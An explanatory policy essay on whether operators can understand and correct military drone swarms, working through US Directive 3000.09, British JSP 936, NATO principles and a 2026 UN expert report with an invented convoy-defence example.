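# Operator understanding and correction of military robot swarms: what policy requires and how to check it

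## Robot swarms, their operators, and four ways to correct them

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another and that a person directs as a group. Most military work on swarms concerns small uncrewed aircraft, though land vehicles, boats and underwater craft can form swarms too. Swarms are attractive largely because they could reduce the number of operators needed. Breaking Defense (2026) noted in January that a conventional military drone needs at least one trained operator to direct it by remote control through all but the simplest tasks. In principle, one operator can direct an entire swarm.

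That saving can make it harder to follow military policy, which calls for a person to understand an armed autonomous system, to exercise judgement over the use of force, and to be able to stop the system or have it corrected. The most detailed such policy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (the directive). The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, most recently updated it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days. Whether one person can meet such rules with dozens of machines in the air depends on how the machines choose their actions and on what the person can see and change.

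### What makes several robots a swarm

When NATO's specialists in uncrewed aircraft tried to agree on a definition of "swarm", they found that each community used the word differently. *Defining the Swarm* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated centre in Germany, proposed a minimum definition that all of them could accept, which was a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. This definition deliberately covers only what an outsider can observe, because someone defending against a swarm can see coordinated movement but not whether shared software or fifty separate pilots produce it. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes the human role by defining a swarm as at least three drones, and up to thousands, that carry out missions cooperatively with limited need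 for human attention and control.

The outsider's definition is too broad for a person who has to correct a swarm, because it leaves out the source of the coordination. GAO distinguishes several sources. In an aerial light show, engineers fix every flight path before take-off. Under centralised control, a ground station or a lead drone directs the other drones. Under distributed control, the drones exchange information and work out their movements among themselves, so nobody can look up in advance where a given drone will be.

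Under distributed control, a group of robots can do things that no single robot does. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, which *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) defines as a large-scale pattern that arises from local perception, interactions between neighbours, and feedback between robots and their surroundings. No individual robot's program contains the pattern, and no central controller prescribes it. For example, a ring of drones might close up after losing a member, although no line of code describes a ring. According to *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), such groups are hard to break because the members are so similar that losing one matters little, there is no single point of failure, and the group can reorganise itself as the situation changes. The drawback for the operator is that a group without a central controller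 also has no central record of why it acted as it did.

Flying many drones at once does not make them a swarm in this sense. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, 117 quadcopters rose from trucks parked near Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers. The drones had some onboard autonomy, but Ukrainian operators piloted them remotely, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Robert Tollast calls the raid "swarm-like" in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He argues that current technology is best described as one operator controlling several platforms, and that collectively intelligent drones have not yet appeared on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He also recalls a 2007 prediction that one controller could never reliably handle more than five vehicles, and puts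 the present figure at 100. That figure is the number of machines a person can direct, which is probably larger than the number they can understand.

American programmes aim to build the stricter kind of swarm. Shield AI is putting its Hivemind software into LUCAS attack drones, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that groups of them should manoeuvre together without human intervention while a single operator controls any decision to strike. The company also told reporters that the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026). The two descriptions are consistent only if "act" does not include firing. There is a similar tension in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon effort to test and field swarms of at least four drones from different makers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone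 swarm 'crucible'* (2026) reports that officials asked industry for decentralised control, emergent behaviours and "minimal operator intervention", all under "meaningful human command".

### An invented example: the convoy

In an invented example, a supply convoy drives along a road within reach of enemy attack drones. One operator, riding in the convoy, supervises 24 interceptor drones that fly around it. Their task is to destroy incoming attack drones before those drones reach the trucks. Each interceptor has a camera and a radio link to its neighbours, runs the same software, and observes only its own part of the sky. The commander allows the interceptors to engage only uncrewed aircraft, and only within a fixed distance of the road.

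In a variant of the case, the commander sends the same 24 drones ahead of the convoy to find and strike vehicles. The targets may now have people in them, the drones are further from the operator, and the directive's weapon categories, which the approval rules depend on, may apply differently.

Both versions are plausible. Tollast traces military interest in swarms partly to convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers watching for roadside bombs from gun turrets were exposed to snipers. Interceptor drones that hunt other drones are already in use in Ukraine.

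### How a policy model learns, and why its reasons are hard to read

A robot's policy model is the program that turns what the robot observes into its next action. ("Policy" alone will mean a government rule.) Engineers can write this program by hand, as a list of instructions, but for teams of robots they often train a deep neural network instead. They do this through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a common score. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard version of this method, and the convoy's interceptors could have learned this way.

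Training takes place in a simulator. At each time step, every drone receives a partial observation *z* of its surroundings, and the policy model gives each possible action *u* a probability, written π(*u* | *z*). After the drones act, the simulator advances and gives the team a shared reward *r*, which is high if the convoy is safe and low if an attacker gets through. The aim is to maximize the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

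A second network, the critic, estimates how well the team will do from a given situation. An action's advantage, *A*, is its result minus the critic's estimate. Training adjusts the policy model to raise the average of log π(*u* | *z*) × *A*, which makes actions that turned out better than estimated more likely in similar circumstances, and those that turned out worse less likely. The algorithm that Zabounidis and colleagues used limits the size of each adjustment and adds a small bonus for variety, so that the model keeps trying different actions. They trained for 10 million time steps on each scenario of a simple game of tag between small teams. After training, every robot runs a copy of the same model on its own observations, and two robots behave differently because they observe different things.

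No one writes down a reason at any point in this process. The finished model is a large collection of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them whether an interceptor turned because of an attacker or a bird. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that when a network goes straight from raw observations to actions, it is unclear what information the model has extracted from those observations. The reward scores the team's results and does not explain why any one drone turned.

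Working in a team makes this worse, because one robot's error changes the conditions for all the others, and the errors compound. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used, also makes it worse. When the researchers moved their game from the simulator to four small wheeled robots, speeds and accelerations no longer matched the simulator's. Tagged robots, which had vanished in the simulation, now had to drive out of the play area and were in the way as they left.

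Suppose six of the 24 interceptors suddenly leave the north side of the road. They may have detected a second wave coming from the south, in which case the operator should leave them alone, or they may be chasing birds. Both cases look the same to the operator. Zabounidis and colleagues say the purpose of an explanation is to let an operator tell a robot that is in error from one that is behaving correctly in a non-obvious way.

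### Who has to understand what, and when

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, has said that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He was speaking at the launch of a $100 million competition, announced in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into machine instructions. "The human" refers to at least four people, who need different things at different times.

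The operator runs the system during a mission. The fullest account of what the operator needs comes from civilian work on robots that inspect offshore energy platforms. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) divide the supervisor's job into planning, monitoring and adapting. Before the mission, the supervisor must be able to inspect a plan, compare it with alternatives and approve all or part of it. During the mission, the supervisor must follow what the robots are doing and why. For example, an underwater vehicle may spiral upwards for no visible reason, and when the supervisor asks why, the system answers that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix. When something unforeseen happens, the supervisor must decide whether to replan or take direct control, and a supervisor with many robots may be overloaded at that moment.

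An operator's confidence is poor evidence of this understanding. Hastie and colleagues had 25 volunteers deal with a simulated oil-rig emergency twice, once choosing which robots to send and once only approving a robot assistant's proposals. The amount of control made no significant difference overall. But the median error rate that volunteers expected from the assistant was 10 per cent among those who approved proposals first and 20 per cent among those who chose robots first. Expectations of error thus varied with the order of the sessions, which is no guide to an assistant's reliability, although this result comes from one questionnaire item and a small group recruited on a campus.

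The commander authorises the use of the system and sets its limits, so the commander must gain most of their understanding of it before take-off. In the convoy case, the commander would need to know how well the interceptors distinguish attack drones from other aircraft, in what weather and terrain that performance holds, and what happens if the radio link fails. Afterwards, the commander has to answer for the result. Under the White House memorandum, commanders at every level remain responsible for seeing that the use of AI respects civil liberties and constitutional protections, and this accountability is meant to keep pace with what AI can do.

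The developer builds and trains the policy model and knows better than anyone which conditions the simulator covered. The developer is usually absent during the mission but afterward needs logs good enough to trace a failure to its cause.

The approving official decides whether a type of system may go ahead. For some autonomous weapon systems, the directive requires senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the system before formal development and again before fielding. These officials never see the six interceptors leave the north side of the road, so they need test results that show how the system and the people using it perform across many such moments. A live display of a drone's reasons might help the operator a great deal but be useless to the approving official unless someone has also measured what operators manage to do with it.

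### Four kinds of correction

An operator's understanding of a swarm matters here mainly for what it lets the operator do. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS interprets the June 2026 memorandum as requiring "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. "Corrective action" can mean any of four things, and a system may allow some but not others.

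**Stopping** means ending an action or a whole mission, such as by calling off an attack, recalling the drones or grounding them. To do this, the operator needs a working link, enough time and the knowledge that something is wrong, but doesn't need to know the cause first.

**Redirecting** means giving the system a new order, which it carries out with the same policy model. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) distinguishes direct ways of doing this, such as selecting a different algorithm or steering a leader robot, from indirect ones, such as changing the spacing between robots or marking areas to avoid. The software in the Pentagon's prize competition would let people redirect a swarm in ordinary language by stating the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. A new order changes what the robots are trying to do but not their estimate of their surroundings.

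**Concept correction** addresses that second problem. It requires a policy model that first predicts features people recognise, such as "opponent within range", and then acts on them. When a prediction is wrong, the operator overwrites it, which researchers call intervention, and the robot acts on the corrected value. The operator has to know which prediction is wrong and what the true value is, which is much more than stopping requires.

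**Retraining or reprogramming** changes the policy model. The developer does this after the mission. The change affects every later mission and can improve or worsen performance, so the system needs to be tested again.

A fault in the convoy case shows how much these four ways to correct a swarm differ. One interceptor mistakes a friendly surveillance drone returning to the convoy for an attacker.

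| Correction | What the person does | What is still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The operator calls off the interception | The interceptor still misreads the friendly drone, and one defender is out of action |
| Redirecting | The operator orders the interceptors to leave that sector alone | The misreading persists, and real attackers can use the sector |
| Concept correction | The operator changes "attacker" to "friendly" for that drone | The model may make the same mistake with the next friendly drone |
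| Retraining or reprogramming | The developer adds friendly drones to the training and tests the model again | Nothing, if the retraining works, but it comes too late for this mission |

An operator who takes over one drone by remote control combines two corrections, first stopping the policy model on that drone and then doing the model's job by hand. This is rarely practical with 24 drones, and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre expects that some swarms will not allow a person to control an individual member.

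Swarm Forge presents a harder case. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon wants "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and types of classification during a mission. Lowering the threshold at which the interceptors treat an object as an attacker changes how they classify everything they meet afterward, so it is reprogramming rather than the correction of one mistaken value. It would also happen mid-mission, without the testing that would normally come before the next flight.

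## Turning the US directive into a list of checks

The directive is a 24-page internal order on how the Pentagon's own organisations must design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. It does not list in one place what an operator must be able to understand or correct. The relevant duties are spread across a policy section, the responsibilities of about a dozen officials, a section on testing, the criteria for approval, and a glossary whose definitions affect the meaning of the rest. An assessor has to confirm that they have the right version, then collect these duties.

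### Which version is in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in May 2017. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The update came largely because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new text an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

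The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* share a central requirement that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some smaller changes matter for understanding and correction. The 2023 text replaces "human operator" with "operator", which its glossary defines as a person. The limits on an engagement used to concern time, and now also cover geographic area. The 2023 text adds a requirement that staff be able to explain the technology, as well as the department's AI ethical principles, which date from February 2020. It drops the requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets if it loses communications. This removes less protection than it seems to, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would no longer fit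 the definition of semi-autonomous.

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for the update and called for annual reviews after that. It gave the order to the "Secretary of War" because the Pentagon now uses Department of War as a secondary name, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum prescribes very little of the update's content. The update must account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command, and agree with the memorandum's general policy that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Horowitz, who had left government by then, wrote in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that people had already expected an update and that its value would depend on its substance, which was still unknown.

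News coverage up to early December 2026, three months after the deadline, appears to contain no report that the Pentagon has issued an update. That is weaker evidence than a Pentagon statement that none exists, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex that the public would not see. But an order to revise a directive does not repeal it. The 2023 text cancelled its predecessor by name on its cover page, and a successor would presumably do the same. Until one appears, the 2023 text remains the one to use, and an assessor should check the department's public directives website before relying on any paragraph number below.

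### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it. "Select" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, so a weapon that only flies, navigates and avoids obstacles by itself is not autonomous in this sense.

An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It selects and engages targets without needing the operator's approval in advance.

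A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, it may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. The operator must still decide which targets it engages.

The boundary therefore depends on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense glossary defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as one model of tank.

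The convoy's 24 interceptors can be semi-autonomous or autonomous with the same software, depending on the operator's order. If the operator marks eight attack drones approaching from the north and tells the swarm to destroy those eight, the interceptors are semi-autonomous, even if they divide the targets among themselves and choose when to strike. If the operator tells them to destroy any attack drone that comes near the road, the operator has named only a class and the swarm selects the targets. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, and it counts as operator-supervised only if the operator can call off an interception in time. In the variant where the drones go ahead to strike vehicles, they are semi-autonomous if told to destroy "that column of trucks", which is a specific target group, but autonomous if told to destroy "enemy trucks".

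Suppose four more attack drones join the eight that the operator has already marked. The glossary does not settle whether the enlarged flight is still the group the operator selected. It also sets no limit on the time between selection and strike. A swarm that loses sight of its targets for ten minutes may find a different formation in the same place.

These distinctions are disputed outside the Pentagon too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS wants a larger change. It argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike has become a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should cover it as well as the drone that carries out the strike. For a swarm,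 it would be sensible to examine this software, because it contains the coordination that an operator has to understand, which is not in any one aircraft.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government's official explanation is in an August 2018 white paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement over the use of force means wider human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

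So the standard does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive's structure also leads to this conclusion. It defines a class of weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, and sets out how officials may approve them. Those weapons could not be allowed if the directive required a person to approve every engagement. Horowitz acknowledged in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

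Officials sometimes describe the directive in stronger terms than its text supports. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase "in the loop". People often use it to mean that the machine waits for a person's approval, which the directive doesn't require. The remark is defensible only if "in the loop" also covers the person who activated the weapon and the commander who set its limits.

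### Six checks

The standard alone is too flexible to test, but the clauses around it are more concrete. The ones about understanding and correction fall into six groups. This grouping is an interpretation, and the department publishes no such list.

| Check | Where it comes from in the 2023 text | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator can read the system's status | 1.2.a(3), 4.1.d(5) | Trials in which trained operators use the display to say what the swarm is doing and what they must do themselves |
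| 2. Operators and commanders understand its functioning and limits | 2.9.b(7) and (8), 3.a, 4.1.d(1) and (4) | Training records, and tests of whether these people can predict when the swarm will fail |
| 3. Relevant personnel can explain and audit it | 1.2.a(2)(c), 1.2.f(3) | Named staff who can account for a past failure from logs, training data and design records |
| 4. The operator can stop it | 1.2.a(3)(c), 1.2.f(5), glossary | Timed trials of calling off an engagement, including trials with a jammed radio link |
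| 5. It keeps to its limits or asks | 1.2.a(1)(b), 4.1.c(2) | Trials that push the swarm towards the edge of its permitted time, area and task |
| 6. Faults can be corrected quickly afterwards | 3.b, 3.c, 4.1.d(3)(b) | A timed repair of a planted fault, followed by new tests |

Paragraph 1.2.a states policy for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and the duties in 2.9 and Section 3 are almost as broad. Paragraph 4.1 applies only to systems that need senior review. Before formal development, under 4.1.c, officials verify mainly that the design includes the necessary capabilities and that test plans exist. Before fielding, under 4.1.d, they verify that developers have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine, training and system capabilities together let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. This demonstration has to include people, so a report on the accuracy of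 the policy model would not be enough.

The directive sets no pass mark for any of the six. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the department's chief AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. An assessor therefore needs each programme's own thresholds, and should ask for them before seeing the test results.

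#### Reading, understanding and explaining

The first check concerns the live display. Paragraph 1.2.a(3) requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. It must also "provide transparent feedback on system status". "Status" is hard to check because the glossary doesn't define it directly. The closest entry is "operating state", a variable or set of variables reflecting the status of the system. Battery level, position, radio link and mode would all count.

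When six interceptors leave the north side of the road, a display that labels them "pursuing" gives accurate feedback on their status but doesn't tell the operator whether they are pursuing attackers or birds. The display passes on a literal reading of the directive, but fails on a stricter reading that applies the purpose stated at the start of the paragraph, which is that operators should be able to make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. The stricter reading seems better, partly because the directive lists faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of weapon failure. It is also easier to test. Testers can give trained operators the display, stage both attackers and birds, and count how often the operators make the right decision.

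The second check is whether operators and commanders understand the system before the mission starts. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. Commanders who set a mission's limits need this training because they can't set them well without knowing where the swarm is unreliable. This understanding is general, so a commander may know that the interceptors confuse birds with drones at dusk without knowing whether it is happening now.

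Trainers can teach only the limits that testers have found. Section 3 requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive never mentions swarms, but this clause suits them best. Testers can vary the number of drones, the weather, the losses and the enemy's tactics over many simulated missions and look for group patterns that no one designed. They might discover that all 24 interceptors chase the first attacker and leave the trucks undefended against the second. That result should go in the training course as well as the test report.

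Section 3 also requires testers to verify that a system's AI is robust according to its design requirements. The directive does not give detailed protocols for this testing, but it does require it, so NOTUS was partly misleading when it wrote in June that the directive does not cover testing protocols for AI.

The third check depends on the word "by" in paragraph 1.2.a(2)(c), which calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent, open to audit and "explainable by relevant personnel". This wording requires that the personnel be able to give the explanation, not that the machine produce one. The text does not define "relevant personnel", who could equally be operators, test engineers or accident investigators. They must be able to explain the technology and its data sources, which may or may not include explaining a single decision.

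A developer of an ordinary neural network could argue from this wording that the system already meets the requirement. The staff can describe the simulator, the reward, the training data and the tests, even though nobody can say why interceptor 14 turned south. Under the "traceable" principle in 1.2.f, relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, development processes and operational methods, with auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation. Most of that concerns how people built the system, which partly supports the developer. But an audit that cannot trace an unintended engagement to a cause is of little use, and the paragraph makes the required degree of explanation depend on the potential consequences of such an engagement. The interceptors defending the convoy might therefore pass on good documentation alone, while the same drones sent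 ahead to strike vehicles with people in them should have to meet the stricter reading.

Pentagon programmes do not always follow the department's principles for AI. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon weapon or tool with AI, and published the results in October 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which evolved from the earlier ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Still, the division that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts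 by February. An assessor should ask for evidence of traceability and not assume that a programme follows the principles.

#### Stopping, keeping to limits and repairing

Several parts of the directive cover stopping a system, and they differ in strength. The interface must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. The "governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither clause sets a time limit, and the principle doesn't require the operator to be the one who stops the system. Only the definition of an operator-supervised system sets a deadline. The operator must be able to end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

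Under that definition, the operator must be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A swarm that an operator can stop only by radio will have trouble meeting this requirement, because an enemy can jam the radio. The designers could have each interceptor break off when it loses contact for a set number of seconds, but jamming would then also stop the interceptors from defending the convoy. With either design, a trial on a clear day with a perfect link provides little evidence that the operator could intervene during a failure.

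The fifth check is the one the swarm must perform itself. Under 1.2.a(1)(b), it must complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". For example, an interceptor chasing an attacker towards the edge of the permitted strip along the road must turn back or ask the operator before leaving the strip.

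This assumes that someone has written the intentions down in a form that software can apply. That is easy for a limit on distance from the road, but harder for "only uncrewed aircraft", which depends on a classifier that may be wrong. If an interceptor mistakes a small crewed aeroplane for a drone, it will break the commander's limit without detecting a breach, so it will neither stop nor request operator input. Tests of this clause therefore have to compare the swarm's behaviour with what was really there, because the swarm's log can only show that it stayed within its limits according to its own data.

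The last check requires testing to confirm that the autonomy algorithms of a system with AI "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before the system is fielded, officials must see a demonstration that developers can reprogram it fast enough to allow "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that come to light later. The directive doesn't specify whether "timely" means hours or months.

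The testing rules rightly slow reprogramming. After the first operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, and a change in how the system moves between operating states may require testing the whole system again. In the convoy case, a model retrained to recognise the friendly surveillance drone may have become worse at recognising attackers. The time that matters to an assessor therefore includes both retraining and testing, from the discovery of the fault to the return of a tested model. The testing requirement also complicates Swarm Forge's plan to adjust classification thresholds in the field.

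### No duty to correct a robot's beliefs during a mission

The directive covers the four kinds of correction unevenly. It requires a means of stopping and, for systems with AI, a means of reprogramming. It supports redirecting only indirectly, through the duty to let people exercise judgement and the clause on additional operator input. It does not mention concept correction, the overwriting of a single mistaken value. The word "correction" occurs once in the directive's requirements, in the clause on reprogramming.

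The clause on operator input comes nearest. An interceptor that asks "Is this one friendly?" when unsure, and acts on the reply, would satisfy the clause well. But the clause doesn't require this design. Terminating the engagement is enough, so a developer can comply without building any channel for input. "Input" could also mean a bare yes or no. Most importantly, the duty begins when the system can't stay within its limits, and it depends on the system recognising this.

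The friendly surveillance drone is uncrewed and close to the road, so when an interceptor mistakes it for an attacker, every limit the commander set appears to hold and nothing triggers a check with the operator. The operator can call off the interception, and the model can be retrained after the mission, but the directive does not require a way for the operator to tell the swarm during the mission that the drone is friendly and have it continue defending the convoy with that correction.

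The central standard only partly fills the gap. It allows reviewers to refuse to approve a weapon if they decide that an operator cannot exercise appropriate judgement over it without being able to correct its beliefs. But it does not require them to do so, and a developer reading the text beforehand would not learn that they might.

The update might change this, because the White House memorandum requires it to be consistent with a policy that AI be "steerable" and "controllable". Controllability includes corrective action, and the memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A robot's estimate of whether an aircraft is friendly could well count as internal behaviour. But the definitions don't specify who does the shaping or when, so retraining at a developer's laboratory would satisfy both. Operators will be guaranteed the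 power to shape internal behaviour during a mission only if the update explicitly requires it.

### When the fight is too fast for the operator

Fast attacks threaten the whole scheme. Suppose that 40 attack drones reach the convoy within one minute. An operator who gave each of them three seconds would need two minutes. The obvious solution is to let the interceptors select their own targets and say that the appropriate level of human judgement in such a fight is low. If attackers then get faster, the appropriate level falls again. Because the standard has no minimum, each step looks reasonable compared with the last, and eventually a weapon could satisfy it with hardly any human judgement. This is possible because of the flexibility that the 2018 white paper presents as a strength. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text was drafted to adapt to new technologies, which a critic could see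 as the problem.

The reply is that people can exercise judgement before the fight. Engineers do so when they decide which objects the interceptors can treat as targets, planners when they choose the route and the permitted strip beside it, and commanders when they authorise the mission and set its limits. The directive supports this reading. Under 4.1.c(1), reviewers look for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon", and under 1.2.b the duty of appropriate care falls on those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as on those who operate it. Militaries have long made some decisions in advance, as with artillery, where nobody re-examines the target while the shell is in the air.

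The reply is partly right, but a commander judging in advance can only consider kinds of targets, and a particular target may be an exception. The commander who allowed the interceptors to attack any uncrewed aircraft near the road was assuming that no friendly drone would be there. How much this matters depends on the mission. Around the convoy, nearly everything uncrewed that flies straight at the trucks is hostile, and a mistake usually destroys only a machine. In the variant where the drones go ahead to strike vehicles, a truck that was military at noon may be carrying civilians by three o'clock, a change that a judgement made at noon does not cover.

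Moving human judgement earlier makes some of the checks more important. If the operator has no time to assess each target, the commander's understanding of the swarm's limits and the swarm's ability to stay within them must make up for that missing assessment. To keep the standard meaningful, an assessor can ask who made each decision about force, when they made it, and what they knew, because calling the level of judgement appropriate doesn't help if nobody made the decision.

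A firm minimum would have to come from a new directive or from Congress. Horowitz suggested legislation that puts the human at the centre of decisions to use force. The Senate's defence bill, as it stood in June, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it leaves the phrase as open as the directive does.

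## How Britain, NATO and UN negotiators word the requirement

Suppose the convoy is British, the 24 interceptors are American, and both armies are serving under NATO command. The directive governs how the Pentagon approves the interceptors and how Americans operate them. If a British soldier operates them, the British Ministry of Defence's rules also matter, as do NATO's principles and any treaties each government has joined. An assessor would then need to check more than the six points drawn from the directive.

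### Britain: understanding as part of the design

The main British rulebook is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. One of its five principles, "understanding", comes from the ministry's earlier policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022). Relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and designers must explicitly provide the means for it. This wording, unlike the directive's, lets the assessor ask which feature of the interceptors helps people understand them.

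The 2022 statement accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. It allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, provided that the audit satisfies those formally responsible. A policy model that nobody can interpret could therefore meet the requirement if testers have examined enough of its decisions.

Operators need most of this understanding before a mission. According to *Principles into Practice*, a British teaching resource on military ethics, JSP 936 requires suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand a system's behaviour and limits. This is similar to the directive's training requirement.

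For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the 2022 statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean real-time supervision or control through operating parameters that people set beforehand. A British commander could therefore meet the requirement by fixing the interceptors' area and permitted targets, even if no one could correct them in flight. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the wider British position as "meaningful human control" achieved through such involvement. Britain accepts the word "control" but counts decisions made in advance as a form of it.

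JSP 936 binds the ministry's own people and affects suppliers through British contracts. It does not bind the American company that built the interceptors for the Pentagon. If Britain borrows the interceptors rather than buying them, the assessor should find out who in the ministry accepted the American test evidence, because that person may have had no contract under which to demand more evidence.

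### NATO: understandable, but to whom?

NATO allies endorsed six principles of responsible use for military AI in 2021. One, explainability and traceability, commits NATO and its members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification, assessment and validation by the alliance or by individual nations. The principle does not specify who must understand the application or when. Either an engineer reading logs after a mission or an operator reading a display during one could satisfy it.

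NATO's principle of governability covers correction by calling for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Stopping is the only correction it names. NATO also promises "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. This wording resembles the directive's standard, but it applies to all military AI, including software that schedules lorries, and sets no separate test for the use of force.

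NATO has since confirmed that the six principles apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems. They are a political commitment that each ally carries out through its own rules, so there is no NATO-wide legal test of explainability for a swarm to fail. The principles are more useful as a common set of questions. For example, a British assessor can ask the Americans for evidence of "traceability", a term both governments have accepted, and then judge it against the stricter national rule.

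### The UN text of September 2026

The widest agreement comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of a future agreement whose legal status is undecided.

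Paragraph 25, as quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes the weapons in question as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that capability is decisive, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the primary function matters. The convoy's interceptors have orders to hit only uncrewed aircraft, but they still fit the description if they can find and strike an occupied truck.

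The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", in the same paragraph, means a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. It does not include a class of targets from which the system chooses. This closely matches the directive's distinction between eight marked drones and "any attack drone". However, the directive applies that distinction to how the weapon is used on the day, whereas the UN description starts from what the weapon can do. A swarm that an American reviewer calls semi-autonomous might therefore still need to be treated as an autonomous weapon in an allied review, and the assessor should settle this before sharing any paperwork.

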